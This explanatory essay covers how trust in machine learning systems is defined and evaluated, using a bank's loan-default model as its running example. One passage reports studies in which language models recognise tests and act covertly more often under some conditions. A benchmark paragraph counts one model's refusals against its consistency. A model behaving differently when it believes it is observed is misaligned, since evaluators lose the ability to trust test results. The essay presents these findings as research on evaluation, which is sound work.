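# How trust in machine learning systems is evaluated: prerequisites and methods

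## What trust in a machine learning system means

Trust in a machine learning system is a person's attitude that the system will do what they expect, in a situation where they could lose something if it does not. Machine learning systems are programs that derive their behaviour from patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software does. They score borrowers for banks, help doctors with diagnosis, and compose answers in search engines. Evaluating trust in such a system involves asking both whether people trust it and whether it deserves their trust.

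Research on trust in machines began with simpler systems. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when users of computer decision aids followed advice that was plainly wrong or irrelevant. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a similar failure on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The paper also describes the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

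It is easy to confuse whether users trust a model with whether they should. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) looks at studies of methods that show users how a model reaches its answers. Most of these studies ask participants to rate their trust in the model and count a higher rating as a success, usually without a way to tell whether participants should trust it.

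### The loan officer and the model

Suppose a loan officer uses a model to help decide on applications by predicting whether a borrower will default, meaning stop repaying. The model's developers trained it on the bank's past loans, using what the bank knew about each borrower when it made the loan, such as income and existing debts, and whether the borrower later defaulted. For a new applicant, the model returns a probability of default, say 12 per cent, and the officer grants or refuses the loan. If she grants a loan because the model underestimated the risk, the bank loses money and she has to answer for it.

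Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) also use credit scoring as their example in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that the applicant also risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than they deserve. The officer and the applicant may therefore trust the same model to different degrees and for different things.

Trust is a user's attitude toward a model. Trustworthiness is the model's ability to do what the user trusts it to do, whatever anyone believes about it. Distrust is the belief that the model will fail at what the user expects of it. Reliance is the act of following or using the model's output, which other people can observe.

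Trustworthiness, trust, distrust and reliance can each occur without the other three. A model that predicts default well but that the bank has never switched on is trustworthy, though nobody trusts it, distrusts it or relies on it. An officer shows trust alone if she believes in a poor model but never uses it because a bank rule sends all her cases to a committee. Another officer, who has watched the same poor model miss several defaults, expects more of the same and ignores it, shows distrust alone. A trainee shows reliance alone if his manager makes him follow the poor model's scores before he has formed any view of them.

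Cases like the trainee's are fairly common in practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students choosing between human experts and AI systems trusted the experts more but relied on them less. The experts scored well on knowledge, but asking them had social drawbacks that asking a machine did not. The evidence is qualitative, from interviews and sessions in which students thought aloud, so it shows how trust and reliance can diverge but not how often they do.

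Distrust also differs from having no belief either way. The trainee has no expectation about the model, while the officer who saw it miss defaults has a firm one. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, treats trust and distrust as separate phenomena, and its dimensions of distrust include active suspicions such as deception and malevolence. Either the trainee or the officer could give a low trust score, but the remedies would differ because he needs information about the model and she may already have it. In older work, Lee and See use "distrust" differently, to mean trust that falls short of what the automation can do. Mehrotra and colleagues call that under-trust.

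### Two definitions

Later work on trust in machines most often starts from a definition of trust between people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control them.

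This adds vulnerability, which distinguishes trust from similar things such as predictability and cooperation. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that does not make employees more willing to bring him bad news. Likewise, a model that approved every applicant would be perfectly predictable, but the officer would not risk a loan on it. People cooperate with colleagues they do not trust when a powerful boss will punish any betrayal, because then they have little to lose. Mayer and colleagues also separate the willingness to take a risk from taking it, so an officer can trust a model she never uses.

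Their definition assumes a trustee who acts with a will of its own. Of the three qualities they say make someone trustworthy, ability carries over easily to a default model, but benevolence and integrity are hard to find in one. Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and the agent may be automation. They replaced the three personal qualities with performance (how well the automation has worked), process (whether its way of working suits the task) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). The officer can ask about all three. For example, a model designed for car loans may have a good record on them, but it doesn't meet the purpose criterion if the bank uses it for mortgages.

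They also place trust between belief and action. Beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to reliance, a behaviour, if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A count of how often the officer follows the model therefore cannot, by itself, measure her trust.

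Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier reserved the word "reliance" for objects. One relies on a stool to bear one's weight, and feels no betrayal if it breaks. Jacovi and colleagues answer that people can trust AI systems because they attribute intent to them, and use "reliance" for cases where people attribute none. By that rule, whether the officer trusts her model would depend on whether she thinks of it as something like a reasoner, which seems a poor basis for a bank's evaluation. Lee and See's definition avoids this problem, and lets "reliance" refer to the act of depending on a system.

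### Contracts

A person who says "I trust this model" hasn't said what they trust it to do. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, distinguishes "Tasha trusts Marvin" from "Tasha trusts Marvin to lock the door" and calls the second contractual trust. Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is of this kind. They use "contract" to mean the behaviour that a person trusts the system to deliver in a given context, whether or not a legal document exists.

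A model can warrant trust under one contract, meaning a specific claim about its behavior, but not under another. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each applicant, and is right for 80 of 100 salaried applicants but only 20 of 100 self-employed ones. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, but an officer who knows the pattern can still follow it on salaried applicants with good reason. For self-employed applicants, she would do better to reverse its answers. The contract "correct for salaried applicants" therefore holds reasonably well, while "correct for all applicants" does not.

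A contract can cover more than accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues draw other subjects from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, non-discrimination and transparency among their requirements. A model that predicts loan defaults can meet one requirement and violate another, for example by predicting well overall but rejecting creditworthy applicants from a minority group too often. The contract should also specify the context, because a model may perform well on cases like those in its training data and badly on rare ones.

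Unstated contracts cause trouble. The officer may assume that a score covers all five years of a loan when the developers checked it only against defaults in the first year. She then trusts the model for something that no one undertook to provide. Commitment is central to the philosophical account that the idea of a contract comes from, and a model arguably cannot make commitments. Jacovi and colleagues place the obligation on developers, and ask them to say which contracts their models can fulfil.

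### Trusted or distrusted, trustworthy or not

Once the contract is fixed, trust and trustworthiness can combine in four ways.

| | The model can keep the contract | The model cannot keep the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer trusts it** | She lends on good advice. | She lends on bad advice, and the bank takes losses it did not expect. |
| **The officer distrusts it** | She sets good advice aside and makes avoidable mistakes. | She sets bad advice aside and decides by other means. |

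The literature calls the top-right failure misuse, as on the Royal Majesty, and the bottom-left failure disuse, as in the paper mills. The bottom-right cell, well-founded distrust, is a success. No model satisfies every contract one could write for it, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that well-founded distrust makes an imperfect model usable. A study that counts any rise in trust as an improvement would count a move from well-founded distrust to misuse as progress.

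The table leaves out the trainee with no opinion, and it treats trust and trustworthiness as all-or-nothing although both come in degrees, a limitation Miller concedes in his own version. His version also labels the top left cell "warranted trust" and the bottom right "warranted distrust". Those labels are correct only if the officer's attitude has the right cause, which this kind of table cannot show.

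### Warranted trust and appropriate trust

Suppose the bank buys a model with a professional-looking interface, and the interface leads the officer to expect the model to be right about 90 times in 100. If the model is in fact right 90 times in 100, her trust is appropriate, because its level matches the model's trustworthiness. But her trust is not warranted, because the model's quality did not cause it. If the vendor swapped in a model that is right only 60 times in 100 and kept the same interface, she would still expect it to be right about 90 times in 100.

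Jacovi and colleagues explain that an interface misleads easily because a large budget tends to pay for both a good interface and a good model. The two therefore often occur together, although neither produces the other. Mehrotra and colleagues make the same point with a shopping website whose polished design wins visitors' trust before they know anything about the goods. Conversely, trust can be warranted but not appropriate, as when an officer's expectations rise and fall with the model's record but are always ten points too high.

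Experiments suggest that people respond to surface features. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 participants representative of US adults, and asked how strongly they agreed that each answer had qualities such as accuracy and believability. Reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones. The experiment varied the quality of the references but not of the answers, so the result bears on one contract, that the answer has real sources behind it. Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people surer that a language model's answer was right without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

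Appropriate trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. The officer who correctly expects 90 right answers in 100, and therefore follows all 100, relies appropriately on 90 and over-relies on ten. To do better, she must identify the ten wrong answers. If she rejects some of the 90 right ones, she under-relies. Raees and Papangelis stress that general measures of trust miss this case-by-case judgement of advice.

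Researchers do not consistently distinguish these terms. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 16 used "calibrated trust", eight "appropriate reliance" and six "warranted trust", often with overlapping meanings. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, treat appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust as one idea and object to how widely researchers apply it. They argue that matching trust to trustworthiness requires a right answer to check the model against and a settled view of what the decision is about. Their example is a hiker who takes the path that an AI tool correctly identifies as the shortest, finds no shelter there from a storm, slips and is hurt. That the tool deserved trust is little evidence that the hiker decided well. The objection is weaker for predicting loan default, where the borrower eventually repays or does not, than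 for deciding which loans a bank ought to make.

### Confidence and uncertainty

The officer also sees a number with each prediction. A classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into categories, combines the applicant's details into a score, *z*. In the simplest models, the score is a weighted sum whose weights were adjusted during training to fit past outcomes; a neural network computes it through many layers of such sums. The classifier then converts the score into a probability of default between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A score of −2 gives a probability of about 0.12, so the model predicts "will repay" with a confidence of 0.88. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own prediction. The calculation does not ensure that 88 in 100 such applicants repay. Agreement between the model's confidence and the actual repayment rate is called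 calibration, and it has to be tested.

Uncertainty about a prediction has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If a bank has rarely lent to freelance musicians, its model has little data to go on when one applies, and more records of such loans would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome being predicted. Two applicants can look identical on every detail the bank collects, yet one loses her job the next spring. More records of the same kind would not have told them apart, so the bank can only price the risk into the loan. A predicted probability of 0.5 may reflect either kind of uncertainty, and the loan officer cannot tell which from the number alone.

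### Evidence about the system and evidence about the person

The bank can gather evidence about the model's trustworthiness by running it on past loans with known outcomes and by checking its probabilities against how often borrowers defaulted. Neither test requires the officer to take part. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that accuracy figures do not on their own measure trust, since nobody takes a risk on the model when a developer computes them. A "trust score" that a formula derives from the model's outputs is also evidence about the model, despite its name.

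The officer's answers to a questionnaire are evidence of her attitude, and a log of the scores she followed is evidence of her reliance, but neither shows how good the model is. To judge whether her trust is appropriate, an evaluator needs to measure both her trust and the model for the same contract. To judge whether her trust is warranted, the evaluator has to find out whether it would change if the model changed.

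## Conditions that must hold before trust can be evaluated

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) notes that most definitions of trust in AI require risk, uncertainty and vulnerability. A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers trust a model therefore has to observe them when all three are present. Without these conditions, the officers can still fill in a questionnaire and accept or reject the model's predictions, but the results will measure something other than trust.

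### What the situation must contain

The evaluator must first state the contract. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who expects his word processor to handle simple documents well and to crash on long ones. After each upgrade he becomes wary of many of its functions. A single rating of his trust in the program would hide these differences. If an evaluator asks ten officers whether they trust the default model, some may think of its accuracy and others of its fairness to minority applicants. The average of their answers measures a general impression, and the evaluator cannot tell which of the model's results to compare it with.

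The officer must also face a risk, which Jacovi and colleagues define as an unwanted event that may or may not follow from using the system. An officer who already knows that an applicant is bankrupt does not depend on the model's prediction, so a mistake in it cannot hurt her. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) gives a medical example. A patient with a mild illness who takes a harmless treatment without considering alternatives shows confidence in the doctor, meaning that the patient feels sure. If the illness is serious and the treatment may have severe side effects, taking it shows trust. A study in which participants face no risk therefore measures only their confidence.

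A risk that the officer does not know about cannot affect her attitude. Suppose she believes that a second department rechecks every loan, although the bank closed that department last year. She may approve whatever the model recommends because she thinks mistakes will do no harm, and her decisions would look like those of someone who trusts the model completely. Jacovi and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to check that the person regards some of the system's possible actions as bad for them, and that they regard both good and bad outcomes as realistic. Simulations can easily fail the second check. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation whose participants rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

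Trust also includes a positive expectation. A patient who follows a treatment but expects it to fail does not trust the doctor. Vereschak and colleagues say that a study without positive expectations is about distrust, though some participants may have no opinion yet. Researchers have created positive expectations by announcing the system's accuracy, by making its first recommendations error-free, or by keeping its accuracy above a minimum. Earlier studies suggest a minimum of 60 to 70 per cent, but Vereschak and colleagues think even 80 per cent would be too low in medicine. They consider such priming less suitable when the aim is to evaluate the system. An officer's trust is unwarranted if it comes from the experimenter's praise of the model, so a bank testing its own model should record officers' initial expectations without trying to raise them.

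Finally, the task needs a result that the evaluator can measure, because, as Miller argues, people trust in order to predict how others will behave, and trust has no value in itself. Without a result, an evaluator can record a loan officer's opinion of the model but not whether the opinion was right. This condition is hard to meet in lending, because a borrower may take years to default. By contrast, 39 of the 65 quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues examined gave participants immediate feedback on their decisions, and only a handful made them wait, in one case for weeks. Immediate feedback lets participants adjust their trust after every case, which a loan officer cannot do.

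These conditions apply to studies of people and not to tests of the model, which need not put anyone at risk.

### A real choice and a model of known quality

Miller adds that studies of demonstrated trust, his term for trust that people show through their actions rather than report, must let participants choose whether to rely on the system. He argues that trust involves accepting vulnerability, which people cannot do if they have no power to refuse it. If a bank makes its officers follow every prediction, their decisions measure obedience to the bank rather than trust in the system.

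He also requires researchers who test an intervention, such as a new way of explaining predictions, to vary the model's trustworthiness and know, at least roughly, how good each version is. They can then check whether an explanation raises trust in a good version and lowers it in a poor one. They can make the poor version by adding random errors to the good one's answers.

Miller concludes that field studies cannot measure how an explanation affects trust if the researchers cannot change the model's quality. That seems slightly too strict. A vendor's update may change the quality instead, and the researchers can measure the model before and after. The evidence would be weaker than from an experiment, because the officers' workload or the economy might have changed in the same month.

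### Tasks that are too safe or too easy

Many standard machine learning tasks carry no risk for the user. Jacovi and colleagues showed this with ERASER, a collection of datasets for testing methods that explain the output of language models. They sorted seven of its datasets by how much effort the task takes a person and how serious a mistake would be.

They estimated effort from text length, assuming that people depend more on a model when the alternative is a lot of reading. The average length ranged from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or parts of words), and they set the boundary for considerable effort at around 774 tokens, or a few minutes of reading. They ruled out three kinds of task as not serious enough: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering common-sense questions, and answering questions about a short passage. Researchers designed these tasks to test models' language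 skills, and nothing bad happens to a user who gets a wrong answer.

Only two or three datasets met the criteria for both effort and seriousness. In one of them, Evidence Inference, the task is to determine from an article about a clinical trial whether a medical treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or had no significant effect on an outcome. A doctor could plausibly want help with this, and could harm a patient by accepting a wrong answer. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness.

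The effort criterion is the weaker of the two. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that text length is a rough measure, and they accept that even an easy task may require trust if the stakes are high. A loan file may contain only a few dozen numbers and so fail the length test, but a loan officer cannot calculate a probability of default from them in her head. How serious a mistake is depends on how people use the model, so researchers have to describe that use as well as the dataset.

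### How often studies meet the conditions

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers from 2005 to the start of 2021 that reported experiments on trust in which people made decisions with a system's help. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. All 11 described trust as an attitude and eight referred to positive expectations, but only three mentioned vulnerability. Thirteen of the 22 papers used two of those three, the definitions by Lee and See and by Mayer and colleagues. Most of the papers that defined trust therefore mentioned vulnerability, and the larger gap is that the other 61 papers didn't define trust.

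The experiments were also uneven in the consequences participants faced. Twelve studies gave them nothing to lose. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences. Twelve of those 20 involved money, and three made participants wait a few seconds after each wrong decision. Imagined consequences, such as game points, virtual car accidents or harm to fictional people, were much more common. They appeared in 48 studies, sometimes alongside real ones.

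Several of the review's 16 guidelines address these gaps. Researchers should define trust clearly and base the study design on that definition. For example, if they write that trust requires vulnerability, they have to explain what participants stand to lose. They should distinguish trust from confidence, reliance and distrust in their wording. They should also attach consequences to decisions, assess how immersed participants are in the scenario if those consequences are imaginary, and control participants' initial expectations of the system.

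Newer reviews suggest that how papers define trust still depends heavily on the field. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that software engineering papers rarely define trust. Some treat it as how likely a programmer is to accept code suggested by an AI assistant, although many programmers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Papers on human-computer interaction and information systems more often build on an established model of trust, such as Mayer and colleagues' model.

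*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how researchers paid participants in 97 papers, published up to November 2023, on experiments in which online workers made decisions with an AI system's help. In 52 of the papers, participants could earn bonuses, usually for good performance. Eight papers did not mention payment. Only five discussed how the researchers had explained the payments to participants. This explanation matters because participants see a bonus as something at risk only if they know how they could lose it. One of the five studies included a question about the reward in the test that participants took before starting.

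Kaur and colleagues found a higher share of studies with bonuses than the 2021 review found with real consequences, but this is not good evidence of progress. They included only studies of online workers, whom researchers nearly always pay, and did not require the studies to measure trust.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would say that even a study that meets all these conditions measures only reliance, because trust requires something that machines lack. Baltes and colleagues summarise the philosopher Carolyn McLeod's account, in which trust requires being vulnerable to betrayal and relying on the other party to be both competent and willing. A default model can be competent, but there is dispute about whether it can be willing to do anything or betray anyone.

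Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. On that account, people can rely on a machine that has no commitments, but they cannot trust it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, makes a similar argument using three accounts of trust. AI fails the first, which requires the trusted party to have emotions, and the second, which requires that others can hold it responsible. AI meets the third, which Ryan calls rational, but he argues that this account describes reliance, not trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, likewise argues that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. He adds that trust creates moral obligations, so a doctor owes it to a patient to do what the patient trusts her to do.

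If these philosophers are right, people who say they trust a machine may actually mean that they trust someone else. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* takes this view, treating "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it, because only those people can be accountable.

One reply is that the objectors demand too much of trust. In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) argues against Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents covers medical AI. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes Philip Nickel's view that trusting medical AI means giving it discretion to answer important questions, such as which disease a patient has. A bank does something similar when it approves or rejects small loans based solely on a model's output. Nickel's account does not require the system to have feelings, because it concerns the discretion people give the system.

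Another reply accepts that trust involves obligations and argues that machines have them. *Beyond the algorithm* sets out this argument by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp. An AI system has one kind of function because its designers intended it to do something, and another because it has a history of doing something successfully. Both kinds create obligations, and a system is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to fulfil them. Goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary. On this view, a default model has an obligation to predict defaults well. The word "obligation" is the weak point, because a thermostat also has a function and few people would blame it for a cold room. Ryan could answer that nobody can hold the model responsible either.

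Evaluators who use Lee and See's definition do not have to settle the argument, because they can study the attitude under the same conditions even if they prefer to call it "expecting a system to work when one stands to lose". But the objection does suggest a test. If the officer's trust is really in the vendor, it will change with the vendor's reputation and not with the model's quality. An evaluator could show two groups the same model under different vendors' names and compare their trust. Jacovi and colleagues class trust that comes from trusting the developer as trust between people, and say their definition of warranted trust does not apply to it.

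The philosophical accounts also differ on monitoring. Baltes and colleagues report that many philosophers think people can be disappointed, but not betrayed, by someone they are monitoring. On this view, an officer who checks every prediction does not trust the model. The philosophers Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi infer that explanations cannot contribute directly to trust, because reading them is a way of monitoring the system. A bank's officers must check at least some of the model's work, so the definition by Mayer and colleagues suits a bank better because it allows for monitoring.

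### Small payments and imagined dangers

Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to large losses, so most experiments use small bonuses or made-up dangers. Miller argues that the chance of losing a small bonus is a real risk. He cites experiments in which bonuses made people work harder and small sums changed their decisions in economic games. Points in a game can also motivate people. In one experiment in his laboratory, participants set up a leaderboard, and some asked to take part again without pay to climb it. These findings are good evidence that people care about small rewards, but not that they treat a machine's advice as they would if a patient's life or a bank's capital were at stake. Miller warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from such experiments.

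Studies that vary the stakes have mixed results. Kaur and colleagues describe one in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount of money at stake had no effect on trust within the narrow range tested. The two studies used different tasks and measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, combined money with an imagined danger. His 52 participants diagnosed an invented disease from mock X-rays of virtual creatures, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. He told one group that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. He told the other group that the disease was life-threatening and that they would receive £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent.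 He ultimately paid everyone £4.50.

With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but agreed with more of the AI's wrong answers. Johnson had expected higher stakes to make people more careful and reduce over-reliance. The median trust rating was 3.38 in both groups. Both groups also gave the diagnoses a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the scale could hardly detect any extra sense of danger in the high-stakes group. Johnson varied the bonus, the target and the story together, so the experiment cannot show which one changed people's behaviour.

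In a doctoral dissertation, Hösterey used virtual reality to make danger more vivid. Participants worked at different virtual heights and could fall if they made a mistake. Greater risk changed how they used an automated aid but not the trust they reported. In a later study, Hösterey tested whether trust explained the link between an aid's reliability and participants' behaviour. Trust explained the link only when it was measured with a single question and participants faced a risk.

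These studies suggest that even small or simulated stakes can change what people do without changing their trust ratings. Ratings from a study without stakes may therefore look normal but be a poor guide to how people would use the system when mistakes matter. Hösterey cautions that even under risk, trust ratings are a limited substitute for observing behaviour.

### Repairing a study of the loan model

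Suppose the bank is deciding whether to show officers, with each prediction, an explanation that lists the details that raised or lowered the applicant's score. It recruits 60 office staff and shows each of them 20 invented applications with the model's predictions. Half the staff also see explanations. Everyone then answers "How much do you trust the model?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average is 5.4 with explanations and 4.6 without, and the bank concludes that explanations build trust.

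The study does not support that conclusion. The question did not specify a contract, so staff may have interpreted it differently from one another. They had nothing at stake and made no decisions, so they could not rely on the model or reject it. The applicants were invented and will never repay or default, so the predictions cannot be right or wrong. Even if the ratings reflected trust, the bank would not know whether that trust was warranted.

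To repair the study, the bank first chooses a contract: the model correctly predicts whether a salaried applicant for a car loan will default in the first year. It recruits loan officers, who know the work, and replaces the invented applications with 40 past loans that the model did not see in training. Half of the borrowers defaulted, and the bank tells the officers so. Because the outcomes are known, the bank can score every decision without waiting a year. The model gives a yes-or-no answer for each applicant, which the officer may follow or overrule when deciding whether to lend.

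The bank also prepares two versions of the model. The good version is right on 36 of the 40 loans and the poor version on 24. Each version's mistakes are split equally between borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. Each officer works with one version, with or without explanations. She first works through a separate set of practice loans and sees their outcomes, so her expectations come from the model's record rather than from claims about it. Before and after the practice, the bank asks what she expects of the model.

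The bank creates a risk by giving each officer £10 on top of her normal pay, then deducting 50p whenever she lends to someone who defaulted and 10p whenever she refuses someone who repaid. The deduction for a default is larger because a default costs a bank more than a missed customer. Before she begins, she must correctly answer a question about these rules, and the bank asks whether she thinks the model could be wrong and whether she would mind losing the money.

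The payment rule affects what counts as a good decision. The table shows an officer's average loss when her only information is the model's prediction that an applicant will repay.

| | Good version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the applicant defaults** | 10% | 40% |
| **Average loss if she lends** | 5p | 20p |
| **Average loss if she refuses** | 9p | 6p |

The loan officer should follow the good version of the model and lend, but overrule the poor version and refuse. If the bank in this study had paid a fixed bonus for each correct decision, she would have had no reason to treat the two versions differently. Even the poor one is right more often than not, so she would have done best to follow both. Kaur and colleagues found that performance bonuses are most often based on accuracy.

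At the end, the bank asks each officer how much she trusts the model to predict first-year defaults among salaried applicants. Suppose the average rating without explanations is 4.7 for the good version and 4.5 for the poor one, and with explanations it is 5.5 and 3.5. Explanations helped officers tell the good model from the poor one, since the gap between the ratings grew from 0.2 to 2 points. But by the original study's standard they failed, because average trust across both versions fell slightly, from 4.6 to 4.5.

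## Tests, production data and expert review as grounds for trust

The bank could repair its study only because it already knew how accurate each version of the model was. Accuracy figures measure the model's trustworthiness, not anyone's trust in it. Jacovi and colleagues compare inspecting a model to a teacher assessing students, which the teacher can do without depending on them.

Test results can still give people a reason to trust a model. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "extrinsic" when it comes from a model's observed behaviour and "intrinsic" when it comes from understanding how the model reasons. One of their examples of extrinsic trust is a patient who trusts a doctor because she graduated from a school with rigorous exams. If the exams were easy, the degree is a poor reason to trust her, however good she is. Similarly, an officer who trusts the model because it passed a test is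 relying on the test, which supports her trust only if a model that cannot keep the contract would fail it.

### Three sources of evidence

Extrinsic trust can come from expert opinion, data collected after deployment, or test sets. To get an expert opinion, the bank might ask a credit-risk specialist to examine the model and report to the officers. Whether the officers should believe her is a question of trust between people, as Jacovi and colleagues note. She also needs grounds for her opinion, so an evaluator should ask what she examined.

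Every case in deployment data is real, but the bank cannot choose the cases. If no freelance musicians apply this year, it learns nothing about how the model handles them. The bank also has to wait to find out whether borrowers repay, so it may have to use a weaker signal, such as a missed first payment. It never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they received no loan.

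A test set is a collection of cases with known answers. It is usually less realistic than production data, but the bank can design it for a particular contract. For example, to check that the model does not discriminate by race, the bank can assemble large groups of applicants of different races and compare the model's errors across groups. A year's ordinary applications might include too few people from a minority group for that comparison.

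Evidence from either kind of data depends on three assumptions: the data represents the real cases, conditions do not change much over time, and the metric measures what the contract requires. Any of these assumptions can fail for the loan model.

### When test cases do not represent real ones

The first assumption requires correct answers as well as typical cases. A bank's records can fall short on both. For example, if the bank refinances a struggling borrower's loan, it may record the old loan as repaid.

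The choice of test cases is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,500 people applied last year, the bank lent to 1,000 of them, and the model predicts the outcome correctly for 900 of those 1,000, a test accuracy of 90 per cent. But the officers will use it on everyone who applies, including people like the 500 whom the bank refused. Its accuracy across all applicants could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if it is wrong about all 500, to 93 per cent, if it is right about all of them. Testing more approved loans would not narrow that range. The bank could narrow it by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but some of them would default.

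Language models, which the bank might use to summarise application files, pose a different problem because they may detect that they are being tested. The default model does the same arithmetic whether an applicant is real or invented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

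This weakens the first assumption, because a test case with the same content as a real one is still unrepresentative if the model treats the two differently. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. Evidence on whether recognising a test changes models' behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about the test situation. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues recommend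 publishing test results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

### When conditions shift

Suppose the developers trained and tested the loan-default model on loans from a period of low interest rates. Rates then rise, and borrowers with variable-rate debts default more often, although their application forms look the same. The test result was correct for the earlier period but no longer describes the model's performance.

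Data from deployment would eventually reveal the change. But if the contract covers defaults in the first year, the bank needs a year to check it, and its officers keep lending in the meantime. Using the model can also cause a shift. If applicants learn that the model favours people with few credit cards, some may close accounts just before they apply, which improves their scores without making them safer borrowers.

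### When the metric misses the contract

If five in 100 borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95 per cent of the time but identifies no defaulters. Accuracy is therefore the wrong metric for the contract "warns the officer about borrowers who will default".

Fairness is harder to test because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, it has several formal measures and no model can satisfy all of them. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. Ten in the first group and 20 in the second would default. A model that predicts every outcome correctly approves 90 people in the first group and 80 in the second. It satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups, but not demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to make mistakes, such as refusing ten people in the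 first group who would have repaid. The bank has to decide which measure its fairness contract refers to before it can test the model.

### Consistency as a contract

A model can also pass a contract that requires it to be right usually but fail one that requires it to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated how often a single answer was right and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

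| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models, shown in the first five rows, all meet the contract "right at least 95 per cent of the time". They meet the contract "right every time, including on close variants" for an average of 86 per cent of question families. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth, is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but more than 29 points behind on consistency. Its refusals to answer some questions account for 4.4 points of the consistency gap.

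The pattern of errors also matters, because users can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong but cannot anticipate random errors. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a 97.8 per cent chance of getting each answer right would give it only a 70 per cent chance of getting 16 right in a row (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Across all 18 models, consistent and random errors each caused about half of the shortfall.

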